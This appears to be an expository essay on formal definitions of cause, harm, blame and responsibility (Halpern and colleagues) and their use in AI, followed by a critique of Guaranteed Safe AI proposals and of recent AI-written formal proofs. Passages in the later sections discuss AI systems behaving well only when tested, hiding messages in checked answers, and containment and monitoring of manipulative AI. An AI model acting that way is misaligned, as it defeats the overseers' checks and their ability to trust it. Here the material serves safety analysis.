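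| Probability | At the limit | At 80% | Harm at the limit | Harm at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999,999 in 1,000,000 | on time | late | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 2,000,000 | dies | late | 1,000,000.9 | 0 |
| 1 in 2,000,000 | dies | dies | 0 | 0 |

In the last row the choice of speed makes no difference, so neither speed causes the death. Expected harm is about 0.5 at the speed limit and 0.1 at the slower speed, so the slower car is better by that measure, and by expected utility too.

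In the example, however, most people drive at the limit and want a car that does the same, even after hearing these figures. Beckers and colleagues account for this with probability weighting, a method from decision theory that replaces each probability with the weight people give it. If people treat a chance of one in two million as zero, the expected harm at the limit falls to 0 while the harm of arriving late stays at 0.1, so driving at the limit now ranks as less harmful.

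Matching how people feel may not be a good enough reason for a regulator to adopt a rule. If the cars make ten billion trips a year, then at the stated risks the faster cars kill about 10,000 people and the slower ones about 5,000, but the weighted calculation puts both figures at zero. A regulator might still decide that the time saved is worth 5,000 extra deaths, but that decision should be made in the utilities, where people can see and dispute it.

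Beckers and colleagues leave partly open whether policy should follow the way people actually judge risk. They argue that the public will be comfortable with a policy only if the calculation behind it is reasonably close to how people themselves judge, and that a policy-maker has to weigh how people do judge against how they should. They also suspect that ignoring a familiar risk can express a real preference, because people accept more danger from activities they regard as part of normal life. But they note that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 many Americans drove instead of flying, presumably because they overweighted the chance of another attack, and more people died as a result.

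### Harm to many people

Summing the harm to each person in a population does not distinguish a policy that harms 1,000 random people out of 100,000 from one that harms 1,000 people from a single poor minority. Beckers and colleagues therefore have the modeller list in advance the groups that a policy should not single out. If the average harm within a listed group exceeds the average for the whole population by more than $\beta$, they add a penalty $\alpha$ to the policy's total harm.

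The penalty is the same whether a policy exceeds the threshold by a little or a lot. If every available policy singles out some group, the penalties cancel and the policies are again compared by simply adding up the harm.

Beckers and colleagues apply their approach to a standard example in ethics. Five patients will die unless each gets a different organ, and a hospital could save them by kidnapping Billy, a healthy passer-by, and killing him for his organs. Killing him would maximise utility. Beckers and colleagues take the default to be that Billy and the patients stay in their current state of health, and conclude that killing Billy harms him while sparing him harms nobody.

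The claim that sparing Billy harms nobody does not follow from that default. The five patients are ill but alive, so death would leave them below their current state of health. Killing Billy would have saved them, so H1 and H2 hold for all five. If healthy life has utility 1, death 0 and the patients' current condition 0.3, sparing Billy does 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 units of harm and killing him does 1, so a hospital that minimises harm would kill him.

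To avoid this, the modeller has to set the patients' default at death, which is what they could expect without Billy's organs. This is reasonable, since they have no claim on his organs, but it means deciding what people are entitled to before measuring any harm. Beckers and colleagues also suggest treating Billy as a group of one. If the hospital kills him, his harm is 1 and the average for all six people is 1/6. If the modeller sets $\beta$ at 0.5, this triggers the penalty, and choosing any $\alpha$ above 0.5 makes killing him the worse option.

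### Estimating harm from data

As with the two treatments, the amounts of harm in the speed example depend on how the risks overlap. If the two speeds killed entirely different drivers, the same accident statistics would give expected harms of about 1 and 0.6 instead of 0.5 and 0.1.

Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Path-specific harm decomposition* for treatments that affect people in more than one way. They measure the fraction of people a treatment leaves worse off, either directly or through an intermediate effect such as toxicity. In one of their examples, the direct effect harms half the population and the intermediate effect harms the other half, but each offsets the other's harm, so nobody ends up worse off overall.

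Measuring direct harm requires knowing how a patient would do on the drug if its toxicity stayed at the level of standard care, which nobody can observe. Under standard assumptions, a trial can show how outcomes would be distributed across the population in that situation, but not which patients would do better or worse. So even a randomised trial gives only an upper and a lower limit for the harm along each path. Using patients' characteristics, such as age, can narrow the range. The direct harm that Richens and colleagues use for the theft example is also hard to estimate for a whole population, for the same reason.

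### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Assigning blame requires looking at the agent as well as the victim. Halpern worked on blame long before he defined harm.

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, observed that being a cause is all-or-nothing, although some causes seem to matter more than others. They defined an event's degree of responsibility for an outcome as $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. An event that is not a cause has degree 0. When a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote matters, so each voter's degree is 1/6. Each majority voter's degree rises to 1 if the vote is 6–5. Chockler and Halpern used the 2001 definition of cause. Under the 2015 definition, any six of the eleven votes in the 11–0 case are together a cause, and counting the other five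 in that set gives each voter the same 1/6.

These degrees are not shares of a fixed total, since those of the six majority voters add up to 6. They also measure how well a system tolerates faults. If any one of three components can keep a system working, each has degree 1/3 and two can fail without stopping the system.

Degree of responsibility assumes we know all the facts, but an agent has to act without them. Chockler and Halpern therefore defined degree of blame as the degree of responsibility the agent should have expected, averaged over the situations it considered possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has degree of responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10. If the marksman with the live bullets had been certain his were blanks, his degree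 of blame would be 0.

The degree of blame therefore depends on whose beliefs go into the calculation. For example, a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The degree of blame is 0 given what the doctor believed, but high given what the doctor should have believed after reading the literature and checking the patient's blood pressure. Chockler and Halpern said that a lawyer would have to persuade the court of which beliefs to use.

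Finding the smallest $k$ is also slow in large models. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, replace the search with a weighted average over many choices of what to change and what to hold fixed, estimated by random sampling. In their example, a bank checks men's credit and rejects all other applicants outright. Alice has bad credit, but the bank rejects her without checking it. SHAP, a popular tool that divides a model's output among its inputs, assigns about equal blame to her gender and her credit. The new method ranks gender higher, as a careful causal analysis does. However, it needs a fitted causal model, and sampling can miss a dependence that appears only under a rare choice of what to hold fixed.

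### Blameworthiness and its cost term

Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and the agent's other options, although both matter to moral judgement. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, added them. The blameworthiness of action $a$ for outcome $\varphi$, compared with an alternative $a'$, is

$$db_N(a, a', \varphi) = \delta \cdot \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\, 0)}{N}$$

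Here $\delta$ is how much more likely the agent believed $\varphi$ to be under $a$ than under $a'$, or zero if the agent thought it no more likely. The function $c$ gives the expected cost of each action to the agent, and $N$ is a number larger than any of these costs. The overall blameworthiness of $a$ is its highest blameworthiness relative to any alternative $a'$.

For example, suppose six people will die if an agent does nothing. If the agent pulls a lever, five still die, but the sixth has only a 0.2 chance of dying. An agent who does nothing has blameworthiness 0 for the five deaths, which were certain either way. For the sixth, the agent's blameworthiness is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ if pulling the lever costs nothing. If pulling it costs 30 and $N$ is 100, this falls to $0.8 \times (100 - 30)/100 = 0.56$. If $N$ is 1,000, it is about 0.78.

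The cost term explains why we don't usually blame Bob for refusing to die in Tom's place, even though Tom was certain to die otherwise. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admitted that the size of $N$ is somewhat subjective. As with degree of blame, they allowed the probabilities to be those the agent should have had, so a drunk driver who felt safe can still be blamed.

The formula assigns little or no blameworthiness to agents who think their choice makes no difference. A voter who is sure of an 11–0 result has a degree of blame of 1/6 but blameworthiness 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accepted a similar result in a story where Jones poisons Smith, while Black stands ready to make Jones shoot Smith if he doesn't poison him. If Jones is certain that Black would succeed, Jones has blameworthiness 0, even though he intends to kill Smith. They argued that such certainty is rarely reasonable.

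In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) thought that more was needed. His example is two assassins whose bullets pierce a victim's heart at the same moment. Neither could have prevented the death, yet each is clearly responsible. On his account, an agent must first minimise the probability of the outcome and then, if possible, the probability of causing it. An assassin who is sure the other will fire cannot make the death less likely, but can reduce the probability of causing it by not firing. The same reasoning would apply to an AI system that helps with an attack because it expects someone else to help if it refuses.

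### The test for intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner test whether an agent intends to affect an outcome by supposing that the outcome will happen whatever the agent does, then checking whether the agent still has a reason to act. In one example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who is having lunch with Sibella. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would not plant the bomb, so he intends to affect whether Rufus dies. If only Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it, so her death is a side effect.

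Suppose Louis wants both of them dead. If either death were certain, he would still plant the bomb to bring about the other. The full definition therefore uses a smallest set of outcomes that, once fixed, makes some alternative at least as good for the agent. Here the set contains both deaths, so he intends both. The intended result must also be the best one the agent thought possible, so a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation did not intend the death, but did intend to affect whether the patient lived.

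In the trolley problem, an agent pulls a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. The agent would have pulled the lever even if the one person could survive, so the death is unintended. In a variant, the side track loops back and the trolley stops only because it hits the one person. The agent intended the hit but not the death if the model has separate variables for being hit and dying, but intended the death if the model has one variable for both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner thought the single variable appropriate for an agent who cannot imagine the trolley hitting the person without killing them.

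The test also needs the agent's utility function, which nobody writes down for a language model. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention in a way that researchers can test on the behaviour of language models and systems trained by reward, but acknowledges that ascribing intentions to them is contentious.

### Dividing a group's blame

Suppose 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, and so does the same. Their expectations prove correct, and the fish die out. Each fisherman's blameworthiness is close to 0, even though the group could have prevented the disaster.

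Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, first calculate the blameworthiness of the group. They compare the actual chance of disaster with the chance if the members had coordinated, then reduce the difference according to how hard it would have been to coordinate. For example, a group of fishermen is less blameworthy if they share no language than if they could easily have agreed on fines.

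Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's total blameworthiness among its members using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing gains or costs. A member's share is the average amount by which they raise the group's blameworthiness when they join, taken over every order in which the members could join one at a time. This is the only method that meets all three of their requirements: the shares add up to the group's total, they don't depend on the members' names, and a member who adds at least as much to every possible subgroup in one scenario as in another gets at least as large a share in the first. If 100 identical fishermen could have prevented the disaster with certainty and at no cost, each gets 1/100.

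Their larger example is a committee of seven that rejects a good bill, with five members voting no. The first member believes that each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes, that lobbying would have raised those chances, and that changing her vote would have cost her 2,000. Given her beliefs and costs, the group's blameworthiness is 0.390 and her share is 0.073. The second member has the same beliefs, but changing her vote would have cost only 500. The group's blameworthiness is still 0.390, because the best plan for all seven was to lobby without changing her vote. Her share rises to 0.120, because in some smaller groups the best plan was to change her vote. A member who voted yes still has a share of 0.022, because she could have lobbied the others.

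Each member's share of the blame is based on that member's own beliefs and costs, so the shares do not add up to a single total. Friedenberg and Halpern suggested applying the method to crashes involving several drivers and self-driving cars, but someone would first have to choose one set of beliefs and costs for everybody.

### Responsibility between people and AI systems

Applying these measures to an AI system requires an account of what it believed. Beckers represents the system's beliefs before it acts as probabilities over possible causal models and contexts, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner did for people. He counts an action as under the system's control if it results from the program running correctly. This approach requires only a minimal notion of agency, so one can use it without deciding whether the system is conscious.

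Getting the probabilities is harder. An image classifier may estimate a 97% chance that a patient has pneumonia, but that doesn't tell us how likely each outcome is if the system fails to call a doctor. Someone has to supply those probabilities or decide which ones the system should have used.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin take the second approach in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). They object that the Shapley value tends to blame whoever contributes most to a task, and that earlier measures judge an AI system by actual probabilities instead of by the standards it should meet. The second objection is overstated, since Halpern's papers repeatedly allowed for judging an agent by the beliefs it ought to have had.

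Qi and colleagues tested their approach on chest X-rays. A weak model diagnosed the cases it was confident about and referred the rest to a stronger model, which played the role of the doctor. Of the 158 errors, the doctor would have avoided 73. The other 85 would have happened anyway, and the weak model had referred only 2 of them to the doctor. Qi and colleagues hold the doctor responsible for those 2 errors, and the weak model and the designers of its referral rule responsible for the other 156.

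For 83 of those 156 errors, asking the doctor would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues justify the verdict by requiring an AI system always to consider that human help might reduce errors. This is a sensible design rule, but it makes the system responsible for breaking it even when obeying it would not have helped. They also don't say how to divide responsibility between the model and its designers, which a court would need to know.

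In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked ordinary people to rate blame from 0 to 100 after an AI system hacked bank accounts. When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, blame averaged 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user had only asked it to make money, blame averaged 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause, even when the human and the AI did the same thing. Halpern's formulas, by contrast, give two agents with the same beliefs, options and costs the same score whether or not they are human.

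Adding the AI's developer to the story lowered the causal ratings of the user but not those of the AI. Degree of responsibility, by contrast, does not depend on who the story mentions. If the theft needed the developer, the user and the AI, each has degree 1.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants about mistakes for which two teammates shared responsibility. People held a human more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when the teammate was another human, apparently because they saw the AI as constrained and therefore a less plausible moral agent.

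## Causal models in safety guarantees for AI

Definitions of cause, harm and blame help people judge an outcome after it has happened. Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 co-authors, including Halpern, sought assurance beforehand in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argued that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that an AI system is safe to a standard at least as strict as the one for aircraft and nuclear plants.

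Their scheme has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states precisely which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The AI system can remain a black box, because its outputs reach the world only if the verifier approves them.

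In the formal version, a policy $\pi$ chooses the system's actions based on what the system has seen and done so far. For each state and action, the world model $m$ gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification $\psi$ assigns each policy and world model a number $\psi(\pi, m)$ between 0 and 1, such as the chance that somebody dies, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permitted range. Under the definition, the specification should also reflect the risks society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation, and the world model should include every future effect relevant to the specification.

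The guarantee is always relative to the world model, which may be wrong. Suppose a proof covers $n$ steps, and the model has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step. The proven property then holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $\epsilon$ is 1 in 1,000, this bound is about 99% over 10 steps but only 37% over 1,000.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The three scales are separate, so level 3 on one does not correspond to level 3 on another.

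| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, checked against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
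| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Logic that uses neural networks for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts that humans audit | The same search, also using the system's internal states |
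| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything humans might want | The same, guided by the system's internal states |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a measure of how much remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | A proven upper limit on the chance of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

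Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, so ordinary testing does not qualify. Tests can find failures but cannot show that none remain. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Relying on test results also assumes that conditions stay the same. A million safe miles by driverless cars are weaker evidence of safety if human drivers later become more aggressive around them. A system that can tell when someone is testing it might behave well only during tests.

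Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison works best for AI systems whose surroundings are mostly physical, because guaranteeing the safety of a system that advises people also requires predicting what they will do with the advice.

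### Halpern's part in the paper

Halpern is one of the paper's nine contributing authors, listed after two lead authors and six core authors. The author list doesn't include what he contributed. The paper cites his work on harm, causation and nondeterminism. Nondeterminism here means leaving open which of several behaviours will occur and requiring the system to be safe under all of them.

In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues define harm for use in safety specifications. They keep conditions H1 and H2 from the account of Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, but simplify causation to the but-for test. This brings back the problem of Batman's heart attack, because a system could meet the specification while killing someone who was about to die anyway. The simplification also makes every harm a strict harm, since the better outcome in H2 is now what would really have followed from the alternative.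 Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the real definition of causation is more complicated and call theirs a starting point.

Halpern's own views on the risks of advanced AI are hard to establish. He appeared on a panel at the 2024 conference on knowledge representation with the computer scientists Sheila McIlraith and Murray Shanahan. The abstract in KR's *Keynote Speakers* describes a discussion of the field's past and its role in the era of large language models, and does not mention risk. His place among the contributing authors suggests he thought the proposal worth pursuing, but does not show that he shared the lead authors' views on human extinction or on how soon guarantees might be feasible.

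The self-driving car that steered into a fence shows how a guarantee about harm can depend on which options the world model includes. The following calculation is not from the paper, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the car faces that emergency on one trip in 100,000, and the specification allows at most a one-in-a-million chance per trip of strictly harming the driver. In the manufacturer's model, where the only alternative is doing nothing, steering into the fence is never strict harm, so the verifier correctly proves that this chance is zero.

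Suppose the model also includes the option of alerting the driver, and that drivers would then avoid the crash in 30% of these emergencies. The chance of strict harm becomes 0.3 in 100,000, or three in a million, which exceeds the limit even though the car and the road are the same. The definition of a guaranteed safe system does not clearly prevent this, because it requires the model to include the relevant effects of what the system does but does not cover actions its designers left out.

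### When a simple model can replace a detailed one

Any usable world model leaves out most of the world. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2019), Beckers and Halpern defined when a simple causal model faithfully represents a detailed one. Let $\tau$ translate states of the detailed model $M_L$ into states of the simple model $M_H$, let $\tau_U$ do the same for contexts, and let $\omega$ do the same for interventions. They required that

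$$\tau(M_L(\vec u, i)) = M_H(\tau_U(\vec u), \omega(i))$$

for every context $\vec u$ and every intervention $i$ that has a counterpart in the simple model. In words, intervening in the detailed model and then simplifying the result must give the same answer as simplifying first and then intervening. They derived $\omega$ from $\tau$, so a modeller cannot choose a convenient translation for each intervention.

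For example, suppose a detailed model of a car has separate variables for the force of the front and rear brakes, and a simple model has only the total. If the stopping distance depends only on the total, the simple model is faithful, because forces of 3 and 1 stop the car in the same distance as forces of 2 and 2. If the split matters on ice, a total of 4 no longer determines the distance, and the simple model fails. It could still have fitted all past data if the brakes had always shared the force equally.

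The "sound" simplifications at level 4 are less demanding. The simple model may predict a range, such as 30 to 50 metres, as long as the true distance always falls inside it. This is usually enough for safety, though a very wide range would rule out nearly every action.

Researchers use the same idea to study what neural networks compute. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers think one group of its neurons stores the sum of the first two. They run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the activity of those neurons with their activity from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the researchers are right, the output should be (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed this test from 2021 onwards.

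In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network passes this test for any algorithm if the translation between neurons and algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated. They also found perfect matches for untrained language models that could not do the task. The test is therefore informative only if researchers restrict the translation, for instance to linear functions, and they need a reason for the restriction. Halpern's causal models raise a similar problem over the choice of variables.

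If researchers could reliably simplify a network, they might prove things about the simplified AI system directly and need no separate world model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this a possible alternative but note that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays the game well.

### Models of people and society

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that the scheme only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather work out directly what could go wrong.

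Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they write theirs down where regulators can challenge them. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The second argument is weaker, because the AI's knowledge of the world might be stored in a network that nobody can audit, and because the AI needs only one plan that works, while a safety guarantee has to cover every plan it might try.

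*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025), a reply by one of the paper's co-authors, adds that a model can be useful without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough if the danger starts at 60.

This is harder to do for people. A modeller can leave a person's behaviour unspecified and require safety whatever the person does, but most useful advice would then fail the check because somebody could use it to do harm. A commenter asked how anyone would model human psychology soundly, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Ammann concedes much of this. The approach suits fields with solid science behind them, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

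Yet Ammann also hopes to use it on AI systems too manipulative for people to talk to safely. The plan is to contain such a system and release only answers that pass the check. An answer could still carry a hidden message, so Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that it is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. But few practical tasks have a single correct answer, and the same commenter asked how much economically valuable work could meet this condition. Ammann's fallback is to limit how much information the choice of answer can carry, which is more practical but leaves some room for a hidden message.

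In another comment, someone who appears to be Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when arguing that they matter. Ammann's narrower claims avoid this inconsistency, but they leave much of what people use AI for without a guarantee.

### Specifications that miss what matters

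Dalrymple and colleagues agree that "harm" is vague, and that an easily measured substitute can stop tracking harm once a powerful system optimises for the substitute. They reply that most approaches to AI safety need a specification of some kind, and that AI can help by finding cases where two proposed specifications disagree.

Proposed specifications for safe DNA synthesis can differ widely. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubted that anyone would soon prove a synthesiser unable to make dangerous sequences. Ammann proposes checking whether any protein made by a virus could help it enter a human cell. This test is cautious and would also block some helpful gene therapies. It covers only viruses, while the example specification for DNA synthesis in the paper Ammann co-wrote also covers toxic chemicals. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggests instead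 that the machine make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. Engineers could plausibly prove that a machine makes only listed sequences, but the board would still have to decide which sequences are safe.

Ammann also describes a way to avoid specifying safety in full. An advanced controller runs the system, and a simpler, trusted one stands by. The verifier checks only that the trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety if it took over within the next two steps. This makes the proof easier, but the method works only where engineers can say which states are safe and build a controller that reaches them, which is easier for a drone than for an AI that gives financial advice.

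### Proofs and the physical world

A correct proof can also fail in practice because the machine does not behave as modelled. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, a program reads one part of a memory chip so often that bits flip in a neighbouring part. They propose verifying hardware as well, and monitoring the running system so that a backup can take over if the world model's predictions fail.

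The comment, apparently by Hatfield-Dodds, is that such monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This is unfair, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and monitoring checks whether it is. But monitoring can only help if a mismatch between the model and the world shows up before the damage is done.

### What cheaper proofs have changed

When Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024, even simple software proofs took a great deal of expert work. Dickson argued that engineers had known the practical limits of formal verification for decades and that strong guarantees against major AI threats were unlikely in the near term. Commenting on Dickson's post, Omohundro accepted most of the specific points but expected AI systems to become much better at mathematics.

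Omohundro has been proved right on that question. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's AI, Claude, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes security proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

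The library proofs contain all three parts of the scheme. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the details:

- The world model is a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a modelled RISC-V processor and Linux system.
- The specification is that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. It comes from tests that already existed for the libraries.
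- The verifier is Rocq, a program that checks proofs. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq checked them.

The main advance is in the verifier. Claude produced proofs within weeks for 239 entry points, places where a test feeds data into a library. These proofs reach level 9, but the specification is a limited, level 3 property, and the libraries may have other bugs. The world model describes a computer, which people designed and documented, so the work is little evidence of whether anyone can model a patient or an economy.

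Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) made more progress on specifications in *AlphaProof Code*. They proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including that a stolen key does not expose earlier messages. A human-guided AI agent wrote the specifications. About 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. A reviewer can therefore ignore most of the proof and check those 26,000 lines, although an error there could make the rest worthless.

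Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, think that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. They work for a company that sells verification, but the proofs for the libraries and for Signal support their view. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes how an AI-written proof can pass the checker without establishing anything useful. It proposes an automatic test of whether a proved program guarantees at least one result defined in a separate specification. A program could still pass this test if the property it guarantees is true of every number.

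Halpern had worked on a related problem with Hana Chockler and Orna Kupferman in *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* (2008). Engineers can look for gaps in a specification by changing one part of a system and checking whether the specification still holds. If it does, the successful check did not depend on that part. This is a but-for test, so when either of two components is enough to answer a request, both look irrelevant. Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman instead measured each component's degree of responsibility, which is 1/2 in this example.

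If a specification is true of everything, every part of the program would have degree 0, which would warn an engineer that the proof established nothing about the program. Chockler now applies the same theory to AI systems. The abstract of *Using actual causality for debugging and explainability* (Chockler, 2026) calls the theory extremely useful for explaining the outputs of large systems and treats explanation as a way of debugging them. These methods can show which parts of a system a guarantee depended on, but they cannot detect an option missing from the world model, such as alerting the driver.
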